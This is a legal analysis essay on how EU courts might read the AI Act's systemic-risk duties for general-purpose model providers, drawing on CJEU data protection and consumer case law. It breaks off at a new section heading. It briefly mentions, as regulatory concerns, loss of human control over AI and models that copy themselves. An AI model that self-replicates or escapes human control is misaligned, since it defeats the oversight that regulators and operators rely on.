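# How EU courts could read the AI Act's systemic-risk duties: broad and narrow interpretations

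## The duties on the most powerful AI models, and how EU courts interpret laws

The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, adopted by its two legislative bodies, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool that sorts job applications. One chapter covers the "general-purpose" models underlying such products, which are large trained networks that many companies build into their own products. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most capable models have heavier duties because the legislature thought these models could pose "systemic risk".

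The Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Act, this applies whether or not the company has its seat in the EU. The Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these providers through its AI Office. The EU courts have the final word on what the Act means, and they have not yet interpreted any of the few terms on which the heavier duties depend. How much a provider must do will therefore depend on how judges read those terms.

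The calendar explains part of the silence.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The definitions and the first bans on certain AI practices start to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties on providers of general-purpose models start to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers over those providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
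| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | The rules for high-risk AI systems start to apply, in two stages |

The duties on model providers began in August 2025, as the European Commission explained in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. It took no formal decisions under its enforcement powers, so providers had nothing to challenge.

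In July 2026 the legislature amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which mainly postponed the rules on high-risk systems. The legislature also narrowed the definition of "safety component", which it thought too wide. It did not change the classification rules in Articles 51 and 52 and Annex XIII, the duties in Article 55, the Commission's powers and fines for model providers, or the four definitions relevant here. The only change that matters here was to the procedure for codes of practice.

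### Four definitions

The European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces the Act's definitions, and four of them carry the systemic-risk duties.

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many different downstream products, however the company releases it. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It sets no numerical threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say the Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This threshold is only an indication. A model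 that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ operations, while an unusually versatile model can count as general-purpose below the threshold.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that equal or surpass the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This standard is relative, so it rises whenever somebody releases a better model. On a literal reading, a model that was at the frontier two years ago can stop qualifying without having changed. "Recorded" presumably refers to test results, but it is unclear whose tests count and as of what date.

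Systemic risk, in Article 3(65), is the hardest of the four. It breaks into these elements:

- There is a risk, which under Article 3(2) means the probability of a harm combined with its severity.
- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
- It has "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects. The effects that count are those on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
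- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", that is, from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

On its face the definition is cumulative, so a risk that lacks one element is not systemic. But nearly every element contains a vague word. For example, a model that ranks job applicants and marks down women affects a fundamental right, and the harm can spread to thousands of employers. But much weaker models discriminate too, so it is unclear whether the risk is "specific" to high-impact capabilities. A lawyer will probably conclude that it is if they start from the list of protected interests, and that it isn't if they start from the word "specific". The reference to the market also looks odd in a rule that is partly about catastrophes. It is probably there because the legislature based most of the Act on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European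 Union, which gives it the power to regulate the internal market.

A serious incident, in Article 3(49), is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that "directly or indirectly leads to" harm of one of four kinds:

- somebody dies or suffers serious harm to their health;
- critical infrastructure suffers a disruption that is both serious and irreversible;
- somebody infringes obligations under EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights;
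- property or the environment suffers serious harm.

In the definition of a serious incident, the words "leads to" suggest that the harm has to have happened, so a near miss is not obviously an incident. Three of the four kinds of incident include the word "serious", but the one on fundamental rights does not, so a literal reader could count a minor breach of privacy law. The definition also refers to an AI *system*, while the duty to report in Article 55 falls on the provider of a *model*. This mismatch goes back to the Commission's original 2021 proposal, which defined serious incidents but had no chapter on general-purpose models. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate reporting regime in Article 73, and the draft guidance on that regime (European Commission, 2025) expressly excludes the reports that model providers must make under Article 55.

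### Which models carry the heavier duties

A model can enter the systemic-risk class by its capabilities or by a Commission decision.

Under Article 51(1)(a), a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, as measured with appropriate technical tools and benchmarks. Because these measurements can be disputed, Article 51(2) adds a presumption that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission must adjust the thresholds when technical progress requires it. The consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, still has the original figure.

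Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate a model itself, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. It has to find capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the first group. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computation that went into training;
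- the kinds of input and output;
- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- the model's reach in the internal market;
- the number of registered end-users.

The annex contains its own presumption that a model has a high impact on the market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission could therefore in principle designate a moderately capable but very popular model as having systemic risk, even though Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. A court may have to reconcile the two provisions.

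Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will meet it, which can be before training has finished. It may argue at the same time that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The burden of showing this is on the provider, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission expects providers to base the argument on what the model can do, according to a summary of the July 2025 guidelines on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

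The more kinds of risk the definition of systemic risk includes, the harder it is for a provider to show that its model presents none of them. A broad reading would therefore keep more models in the class and add to their providers' duties.

### What Article 55 demands

Providers of all general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish the training-data summary. Some open-source models escape the first two of these duties, but systemic-risk models do not. In Article 55(1) the European Parliament and Council added four duties for providers of systemic-risk models:

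1. Evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, with the aim of finding and mitigating systemic risks.
2. Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
3. Keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report the relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay".
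4. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The article does not specify how much mitigation is enough, which risks to test for, or how many days "undue delay" allows. The meaning of "systemic risk" determines the scope of the evaluation and mitigation duties, and the meaning of "serious incident" determines the scope of the reporting duty. If a court read one more category of harm into "systemic risk", every provider subject to these duties would need tests, safeguards and records for it. The mitigation duty also mentions development, which raises the question of whether it binds a company before release, although the Act elsewhere exempts some pre-market research and testing.

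### The Code of Practice and the guidelines

Two documents fill in the detail, and neither has the force of law.

The July 2025 Code of Practice, drawn up under Article 56, is voluntary and sets out specific measures that providers can adopt. Under Article 55(2), a provider may "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authority has to assume compliance as far as the standard covers the duty. Following the Code is good evidence of compliance but does not create this presumption. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance.

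Until July 2026, the Commission could have strengthened the Code's legal status under the old Article 56(6), which allowed it to approve a code by formal act and give it "general validity within the Union". The European Parliament and Council removed that power in the Digital Omnibus, explaining in recital 41 that codes have "limited legal effect". The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties and publishes its assessment. If it finds the code inadequate, it can still set binding common rules under Article 56(9). A court remains free to find that the law requires more or less than the Code.

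The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 instead address who has the duties. The Commission said that the guidelines do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It also said that it would base its enforcement on them, which probably matters more to a company deciding what to do next month.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the large-scale harms it is concerned with: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incidents, loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and threats to fundamental rights. By including threats to fundamental rights, the Commission takes a side in the dispute over whether they count as systemic risks.

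The Commission can now request documents, evaluate a model through an interface or its source code, and ask the provider to mitigate a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if these fail. Providers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts.

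Article 93, on corrective measures, lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which set the duties common to all general-purpose models, but it omits Article 55. The Commission can demand mitigation from the provider of a systemic-risk model only after an evaluation of the model raises a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The disputed term "systemic risk" therefore limits the Commission's powers as well as defining the provider's duties.

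### Wording, context and purpose

Judges will interpret these provisions using the method that the Court of Justice set out in *Merck* (case 292/82, decided in 1983) and has repeated ever since. They will consider each provision's wording, its context, and the objectives of the rules it belongs to. Wording means the ordinary sense of the words, unless the law defines them. Context includes the surrounding articles, the structure of the law, related EU laws, and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, with which all EU legislation must be consistent. Judges usually find the objectives in the law's opening articles and preamble. Reading a provision in light of those objectives is called purposive, or teleological, interpretation. The Court sometimes considers the drafting history as well.

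The formula is a list of things to consider, with no rule for weighing them against each other, so two competent lawyers can apply it to the same provision and disagree.

Where a provision has several possible meanings and only one would keep it effective, the Court also prefers that one. In *Saarland* (case 187/87, 1988), for example, the Euratom Treaty required governments to send the Commission data on any plan to dispose of radioactive waste, so that the Commission could give an opinion on the danger to neighbouring countries, but it did not specify when. France authorised discharges from its Cattenom nuclear plant first and sent the data afterwards. The Court held that governments had to send the data before the authorisation, because an opinion given after the decision is unlikely to influence it.

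EU law also exists in 24 official languages, and every version is equally authentic. The leading judgment, *CILFIT* (case 283/81, 1982), arose when Italian wool importers contested a charge for health inspections. Italy's highest civil court asked when it could decide a point of EU law itself instead of referring it to the Court of Justice. The Court answered that it could do so, among other situations, when the correct reading is so obvious that it leaves no reasonable doubt. This test is demanding, because a national court must compare the language versions, consider that terms may have a different meaning in EU law than in national law, and read each provision in light of EU law as a whole, its objectives and its state of development at the time. In *Consorzio Italian Management* (C-561/19, 2021), the Court relaxed the language requirement a little, so that a national court need not check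 every version but must take account of divergences it knows about. When versions diverge, the Court looks to the purpose and general scheme of the law rather than simply following the majority.

The legislature explains the purpose of a law in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs of the preamble. The Court constantly uses recitals as evidence of that purpose, but it held in *Nilsson* (C-162/97, 1998) that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. An error in the Digital Omnibus shows why this rule is sensible. Recital 41 refers to providers' right to rely on codes under "Article 54(2)", which is about companies' representatives in the EU. The legislature plainly meant Article 55(2), and no court would let the error change anyone's rights.

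### The method on an invented rule

Suppose an EU regulation on ferries says that "the operator shall provide a life jacket for every passenger." A deckhand finishes her shift and stays aboard to get home. The ferry sinks, and there is no life jacket for her because the operator counted only ticket-holders. A court would have to decide whether she was a "passenger" under the regulation.

The English wording leaves open whether she was a passenger, since she was travelling and not working, but had no ticket. Suppose the German text uses *Fahrgast*, which suggests a customer, while the Danish text uses a word for anybody on board. Comparing the languages then does not settle the question either. The context is more helpful, because another article requires flotation suits for "crew on duty". If "passenger" means a ticket-holder, an off-duty deckhand is the only person aboard with neither a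 suit nor a jacket, and it is hard to believe anyone wanted that. A recital also gives the prevention of drowning as the aim. The court will very likely find that she was a passenger.

Suppose a man fishing from the quay falls in and drowns. The aim of preventing drowning applies to him too, but he is not a passenger in any language version of the law. Even a recital saying that operators should look after people near the ferry could not create a duty towards him.

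If the preamble stated a second aim, to keep small island ferries affordable, the two aims could support opposing readings, and the deckhand's case would be less certain.

According to recital 1, the AI Act aims to improve the internal market, promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and support innovation. Someone arguing for a broad duty will quote the words about protection, and an opponent will quote the words about innovation from the same sentence.

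### A regulation, not a directive

Much of the famous case law on purposive interpretation concerns directives. The AI Act is a regulation, and the difference has practical consequences.

A directive requires member states to achieve a result, and each national parliament then passes its own statute setting out companies' duties. If the Court of Justice reads the directive broadly, national judges must interpret the statute to match as far as possible (*Marleasing*, C-106/89, 1990). But they need not contradict the statute's clear wording, and the directive alone cannot impose a duty on a private company (*Faccini Dori*, C-91/92, 1994). A regulation such as the AI Act applies directly to companies in every member state, so a broad reading of Article 55 would bind providers without a national statute to limit its effect.

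A counterargument is that in a regulation the legislature writes the rule itself, whereas a directive sets a goal for others to carry out. Where the legislature has been specific, as in the four kinds of harm in Article 3(49), a court therefore has less reason to use the law's purpose to fill gaps in the text. This argument has some force, but not much, because the Court applies the same formula to both kinds of law and has stretched regulations too. In *Sturgeon* (C-402/07, 2009), it gave airline passengers compensation for delays of three hours or more, although the regulation's text granted compensation for denied boarding and cancelled flights but not for delays.

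The Court's interpretations also apply to events before the judgment. In *Denkavit italiana* (case 61/79, 1980), it explained that a ruling clarifies what a provision has meant since it entered into force. The Court limits that effect only exceptionally. A 2029 judgment on the meaning of "serious incident" would in principle apply to reports that a provider failed to file in 2026.

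## The case for a broad reading: the record in data protection and consumer law

One argument for expecting the EU courts to read Article 55 broadly is the Court of Justice's record in data protection and consumer law. In both fields, companies and governments have repeatedly argued for a narrow reading of a vague term, and the Court has chosen a wider one to serve the law's purpose. Data protection is the closer comparison because it also regulates technology companies through loose definitions and open-ended duties. The data protection cases arose under Directive 95/46 of 1995 and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced it in 2018. Both laws place most duties on the "controller", meaning whoever determines the purposes and means of processing personal data.

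### Companies that handled other people's content

In 2010 Mario Costeja González complained to the Spanish data protection agency that a Google search for his name led to two 1998 newspaper pages announcing an auction of property over social security debts, a matter he had resolved years earlier. The agency took no action against the newspaper, because a ministry had ordered the announcement, but told Google to remove the links. Google argued that it was not a controller of the data, because its software indexed the web without distinguishing personal data and it neither knew about nor controlled the data on other people's pages. The Greek government largely agreed, as did the Advocate General, who proposes a solution to the Court before the judges rule.

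In *Google Spain and Google* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed. It relied partly on the directive's wording, since Google does decide why and how it runs a search engine, and partly on the directive's objective, "effective and complete protection of data subjects" (the people the data is about). Searching a person's name can give anybody a fairly detailed profile of them, which the newspaper alone could not.

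A second dispute concerned the directive's territorial scope. Google Inc. ran the search engine from the United States, and its Spanish subsidiary only sold advertising. The directive covered processing "in the context of the activities" of an establishment in a member state, and Google argued that selling advertisements was a separate business. The judges held that, given the same objective, they could not interpret those words restrictively. They found the two activities closely enough linked because advertising paid for the search engine.

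After *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos*, Google had to deal with removal requests from individuals, even where a newspaper had published the page lawfully. The London barristers' chambers 5RB noted in its summary of the case that this duty does not depend on the website having a duty of its own. A website may be outside the EU or have a journalistic exemption, so a person who first had to prove that the website broke the law would often fail.

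Eleven years later the Court went further. An unidentified person had posted an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace falsely claiming that a woman offered sexual services. It included her photographs and telephone number. The operator, Russmedia, took it down within an hour of her request, but other sites had already copied it. Russmedia argued that it only hosted the advertisement and had no part in its content, and a Romanian appeal court accepted this.

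In *Russmedia* (C-492/23, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Russmedia was a controller jointly with the anonymous advertiser. Its terms of use allowed it to copy, modify and pass on advertisements, so it was also publishing them for its own commercial purposes. The Court added that excluding an operator from the definition of controller merely because it had not determined the content would conflict with the definition's wording and objective. It had said nearly the same in its earlier ruling on Google.

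The ruling placed heavy duties on marketplaces. According to the Court's press release, *Data protection* (2025), a marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data, such as data on a person's sex life, before publishing them. It must check whether the advertiser is the person in the advertisement or has that person's explicit consent, and refuse publication if neither is true and no other exemption applies. It must also try to stop other sites from copying such advertisements.

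None of these checks appears in the GDPR. Its Articles 24 and 25 require "appropriate technical and organisational measures", chosen in light of the likelihood and severity of the risks to people. The judges derived the checks from this general requirement. They also held that the duty begins "as soon as its service is designed", because the duty is meant to prevent breaches. Article 55 of the AI Act is similarly open-ended, so a court could derive a requirement for a specific evaluation from it in the same way. The analogy is weaker on timing, because Article 25 of the GDPR expressly covers the stage at which a company is still deciding how to process data.

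*Russmedia* has had a mixed reception. Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025) called the ruling controversial because it exposed a company to liability even though the company had followed the existing rules on removing content after a complaint. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, answered that the ruling was not a surprise, because it built on earlier judgments. She did see gaps in the reasoning. EU law forbids requiring hosts to monitor content generally, and the Court said, without explaining why, that the new checks did not amount to general monitoring. She also pointed out that the Court rejected the hosting exemption because of clear wording in the older e-Commerce Directive, so the ruling did not rest on purpose alone.

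Companies will try to confine the Russmedia ruling to sensitive data or to especially harmful content. Tech Policy Press' *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia's Reach in European Courts* collects the available arguments and concedes that none has much support in the judgment's reasoning.

### "Identifiable" and "concerning"

*Breyer* (C-582/14) concerned German federal government websites that stored visitors' IP addresses. A dynamic IP address changes with each connection, and only the visitor's internet provider can match it to a name. Directive 95/46 covered information about an "identified or identifiable" person. A German appeal court had largely adopted the narrower reading, under which an address is personal data for the internet provider but not for a website that cannot identify the visitor by itself. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2016) rejected this, holding that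 an address is personal data for a website operator that has legal means of obtaining the name with other people's help, for instance through the authorities after a cyberattack. Operators in that position therefore needed a legal ground for keeping their visitor logs.

Advocates of a broad reading tend to overstate how much *Breyer* supports them. The judges relied on the word "indirectly" in the definition of personal data and on a recital that mentioned means available to "any other person", and hardly at all on the directive's aims. They also held that a person is not identifiable if identification would be illegal or take disproportionate effort. Their second answer favoured website operators, finding German law too strict in preventing them from keeping the data to protect their sites.

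*OT* (C-184/20) is a much better example. A Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission put the declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner, which can disclose the declarant's sexual orientation. The GDPR prohibits, with exceptions, processing data "revealing" such things as political opinions, or data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. A partner's name does not obviously "concern" anybody's sexual orientation.

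In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union acknowledged that "concerning" seems to require a more direct link than "revealing", but rejected the distinction because context and purpose together outweighed the wording. The GDPR elsewhere defines health data as data that "reveal" something about health, and a narrower reading would undermine the law's aim of a high level of protection. The law firm Matheson told companies in *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* that they now need a legal ground under the special rules as well as the ordinary ones for any data that could indirectly disclose a sensitive fact.

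### Credit scores

*SCHUFA* (C-634/21) is probably the most useful judgment for a broad reading of the AI Act. A lender in Germany refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It outlined its methods, withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and added that its customers made the actual decisions. That last point mattered because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts any "decision based solely on automated processing" that significantly affects a person. If the score only helped prepare the lender's decision, Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA.

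The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) held that producing a credit score is itself a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, there would have been a "lacuna in legal protection". SCHUFA, the credit agency, would not have had to explain the score's logic to the applicant because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not have explained it because it generally did not have the information. The lawyer Boardman explained in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that Article 22 therefore applies to the credit agency as well as the lender. The agency may produce such scores only if it meets one of the article's exceptions and provides the required safeguards.

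Oddly, as Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, this result seems to make whether a score is a decision depend on what someone else later does with it. That may make a provider of an AI model uncomfortable, since its customers decide how to use the model. But the provider can hardly object in principle to answering for other people's use, because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk already includes "reasonably foreseeable" effects.

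*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) concerned how much a scoring company must explain. A mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The GDPR gave her a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good. Austrian law generally denied access to information if disclosing it would compromise a trade secret.

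In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person subject to an automated decision has a right under the GDPR to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. The word "explanation" comes from a recital, not from the article on access. The Court read the two together because the right of access is meant to help people contest such decisions, which they cannot do without understanding them. However, a company need not hand over its algorithm, and a complex formula would not satisfy the duty anyway because few people could follow it. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

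Even after *Nilsson*, a recital can make a vague phrase in an article fairly demanding, and the AI Act's recitals about general-purpose models are long.

### Consumer contracts

The consumer cases concern Directive 93/13, under which unfair contract terms do not bind consumers. The directive leaves most of the procedure to national law. All three leading cases came from Spain.

In *Océano* (C-240/98, 2000), companies that sold encyclopaedias on instalments sued their customers in Barcelona, relying on a clause that gave the Barcelona courts jurisdiction although none of the customers lived there. The question was what "not binding" required of a judge when the customer had not objected. The narrower reading was that it required nothing, since civil judges usually decide only what the parties raise. The Court held that a judge may examine the clause unprompted, because a consumer may not know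 of the right, or a lawyer may cost more than the debt. In *Pannon* (C-243/08, 2009), the Court held that judges must examine such clauses unprompted.

In *Aziz* (C-415/11, 2013), a bank repossessed Mohamed Aziz's home after he fell behind on his mortgage. Spanish law did not let him contest the fairness of the loan terms in the repossession proceedings. He could bring a separate action, but the judge hearing it had no power to stop the eviction. On a narrower reading, the Unfair Contract Terms Directive regulates contract terms and leaves repossession to national law. The Court held that compensation after a family has lost its home is incomplete protection, so the judge hearing the separate action must be able to suspend enforcement. Banks then faced challenges to their terms before they could complete a repossession, and Spain amended its mortgage law within about two months.

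*Gutiérrez Naranjo* (C-154/15, 2016) was the most expensive of the three, requiring Spanish banks to repay billions of euros. The banks had written minimum interest rates into variable-rate mortgages. The Spanish Supreme Court found such clauses invalid where banks had not explained them properly, but allowed refunds only from the date of its own judgment in May 2013, citing the risk of serious economic disruption. The Advocate General was prepared to accept this reading of "not binding", but the Court of Justice held that an unfair term has never bound the consumer and that partial refunds would weaken the deterrent against using such terms.

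These cases show that when a law requires a result without saying how to achieve it, the Court will supply the means. Otherwise, they are a weak guide to the AI Act. The judges intervened because consumers are weaker and less informed than banks. The AI Office may know less about a model than its provider does, but it has investigative powers and lawyers.

### The recurring arguments and the wording of the AI Act

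The nine judgments show which arguments the Court has accepted. Their outcomes were not obvious, since in *Google Spain*, *Gutiérrez Naranjo* and *Russmedia* the Court went further than its Advocate General had proposed. But because the judgments were chosen for their outcome, they cannot show how often arguments from a law's purpose succeed, and the Court has narrowed data protection law in other cases.

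| Argument | Judgments | Closest wording in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The law aims at a high level of protection, so a vague term covers more | *Google Spain*, *OT*, *Russmedia* | Article 1(1): "a high level of protection of health, safety, fundamental rights" |
| Companies cannot open a gap by dividing the work between them | *Google Spain*, *SCHUFA*, *Russmedia* | Recital 101: providers' "particular role and responsibility along the AI value chain" |
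| Judges read definitions widely and exceptions strictly | *OT*, *SCHUFA*, *Russmedia* | Recital 110: systemic risks "include, but are not limited to" the listed effects; Article 52(2): "exceptionally" |
| A right or duty has to work in practice, even if the text omits the means | *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and the consumer cases | Recital 114: obligations "aimed at identifying and mitigating those risks" |

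The argument from a high level of protection has a firmer textual basis in the AI Act, where the phrase appears in the first article, than in the GDPR, where it comes from a recital. Directive 95/46 also had an economic aim, the free flow of personal data between member states, and the Court of Justice still ruled against Google. That weakens the reply that the AI Act also aims to support innovation. Providers can add that Article 1 refers to the harmful effects of AI *systems*, not models.

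The argument about dividing the work applies closely to the AI industry. Suppose a software company builds a tool for hospitals on top of a large model, and patients die because the model confuses two drugs. The software company can see only the model's inputs and outputs. The model's provider has the training records and the means to test for the fault in every other product that uses the model. If the provider argued that a "serious incident" is a malfunction of a system, and that it supplies only a model, it would be making the same argument as SCHUFA, and a court could reject it as the Court of Justice did in that case.

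The GDPR's drafters had apparently not provided for a credit agency standing between a bank and its customer. But the AI Act's drafters knew that models, systems and users come from different companies, and they gave each group its own duties. A judge would have to find that a gap was unintended before filling it, and some apparent gaps in the AI Act will turn out to be deliberate.

Reading exceptions strictly helps the Commission most where a provider argues that its very capable model poses no systemic risk, because the legislature wrote "exceptionally" into that provision. A strict reading helps less with the exemptions for research and development. Recital 25 justifies them by the freedom of science, which the Charter also protects as a fundamental right, and a strict reading would limit that freedom.

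### Individual rights and duties owed to a regulator

The most serious objection to the analogy is that most of the claimants in these cases were people with rights of their own. Costeja González wanted the links removed, the loan applicant wanted an explanation, and Aziz wanted his house. Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter, on private life and personal data, underlie the data protection cases, and the judges assessed each narrow reading by what the individual would lose under it.

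Article 55 of the AI Act gives individuals no comparable claim. They cannot, for example, demand that a provider test its model for a dangerous capability. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national market surveillance authority, and Article 89 lets companies that build on a model complain to the AI Office, but neither gives the complainant a right to the evaluation or the report itself. If a court read Article 55 narrowly, the AI Office would receive less information, but no identifiable person would lose a right.

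The Court has previously distinguished between a law's aim of protecting people and the rights it gives them. In *Paul* (C-222/02, 2004), people who had lost savings in a failed German bank sued the state for supervising it badly. The EU's banking directives listed depositor protection among their aims, but the Court held that they gave depositors no right to have the authorities supervise banks properly.

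Supporters of a broad reading can fairly reply that *Paul* was about who could sue, not how much the law required. A law's aims guide the interpretation of its duties whoever enforces them. In *Saarland* the Court used a treaty's purpose to widen a duty that governments owed to the Commission, though no individual right was at stake. Article 1 of the AI Act refers to the fundamental rights "enshrined in the Charter", and the definition of systemic risk also lists fundamental rights among the protected interests. Judges who want to rely on the Charter can therefore cite the Act's own text.

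Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act made a similar argument in March 2025, while experts were still drafting the Code of Practice. They objected in a letter to the Commission that the draft made it voluntary to assess several risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and argued that a code could not narrow a text the legislature had agreed on. The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights group, also criticised the draft for downgrading these risks.

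The data protection cases also do not fully fit the objection. In *SCHUFA* the judges described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not an individual invokes it. In *Russmedia* they widened organisational duties that a company must be able to show it has met, much as a provider must be able to satisfy the AI Office. That judgment could also have effects well beyond one woman's request. Woods thinks it may force some services to install automated checks or even change their business model.

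Product regulation offers a still closer parallel. In a case arising from a French criminal investigation into a carmaker (C-693/18, 2020), the Court interpreted the EU's ban on "defeat devices", which weaken a car's emission controls in normal driving. The carmaker's software recognised the official test and cut emissions while it lasted. The regulation allowed such devices where they were needed to protect the engine against damage. The Court read this exception strictly. It rejected a narrower reading of the ban, under which gradual clogging and ageing would have counted as damage, because that reading would have left the ban with little effect. In *Mercedes-Benz Group* (C-100/21, 2023), it held that the related approval rules also protect the individual buyer, who must be able to claim compensation. Buyers could therefore base private claims on duties that carmakers had owed to the approval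 authorities.

Article 110 of the AI Act added the Act to the list of EU laws that consumer associations can enforce through collective actions. An association could argue that a provider had harmed consumers by neglecting its duties under Article 55, and the national judge could refer the question of interpretation to the Court of Justice, as Bulgarian judges have done with other questions about the Act. Nobody has yet tested whether a breach of Article 55 harms consumers' collective interests in the sense such an action requires.

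In most early cases, a provider will probably ask the General Court to annul a Commission decision, so the judges will be hearing a company's complaint about an excessive demand rather than an injured person's claim. A broad reading is easiest to defend in such cases if the Commission can show that only the provider could detect or prevent the harm, and much harder if it can show only that it wanted more information.

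## The case for a narrow reading: limits of wording, competing aims and the legislature's choices

A provider that asks the General Court to annul an excessive demand can cite authorities in its favour. The best known concerns cattle, and several come from data protection law.

### Clear wording and the weight of recitals

Gunnar Nilsson had four of his cows inseminated with semen from Belgian Blue bulls, a heavily muscled breed whose calves often need a Caesarean section. Swedish prosecutors charged him and two others with breaking animal-protection rules. An EU directive barred member states from obstructing the use of semen from pure-bred bulls that another state had tested and accepted, and Belgium had accepted these. But a recital in the directive called for breeders to avoid "any impairment of the pedigree" and for bulls to be free of hereditary defects. The Swedish court asked whether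 that recital allowed Sweden to ban the breed.

In *Nilsson & Ors* (1998), the Court of Justice of the European Communities held that a state could not use the preamble to depart from the provisions. The judges added that the recital and the article did not conflict, because the legislature had required the tests to keep defects out of the breeds. This second reason may be as useful to providers as the first, because if the articles already contain the legislature's chosen means of reaching an aim, an authority can't cite the aim to justify further measures.

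*Nilsson* concerned using a recital to depart from an article, but a provider needs the slightly different rule that a recital cannot add to an article. It can cite *Casa Fleischhandel* (215/88, 1989), where the Court said that a recital may cast light on a legal rule but cannot be one itself. It can also cite *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-582/08, 2010) on the limits of arguing from a law's purpose. The Commission argued there that the legislature had left a cross-reference out of a VAT directive by mistake, and that the United Kingdom should refund tax as if the reference were there. The Court dismissed the case because it would not correct clear wording in a way that enlarged a state's obligations. A model provider could argue that the same reasoning applies to the definition of a serious incident, which refers to an AI system and not to a model.

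Only recital 110, and not Articles 3(65), 51 or 55, mentions chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves, harmful bias, disinformation, and events that set off a chain reaction across a whole city. A provider can accept these as examples and still deny that the recital creates a duty to test for them. This makes no practical difference for biological weapons, since mass poisoning affects public health on any reading. It matters more for discriminatory content, which the recital lists without qualification. Article 3(65) also requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities and to have a significant impact on the market, and a court following *Nilsson* could not use the recital to waive either condition.

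This argument protects providers less than they may hope. The rule against overriding the text applies to clear text, and "society as a whole" is very unclear. The Court could use recital 110 to give content to a vague article without departing from its text, as it did with a recital in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Under *Nilsson*, judges probably can't drop an element of the definition, but they can still read each element broadly.

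### The Act's several aims and the developer's own rights

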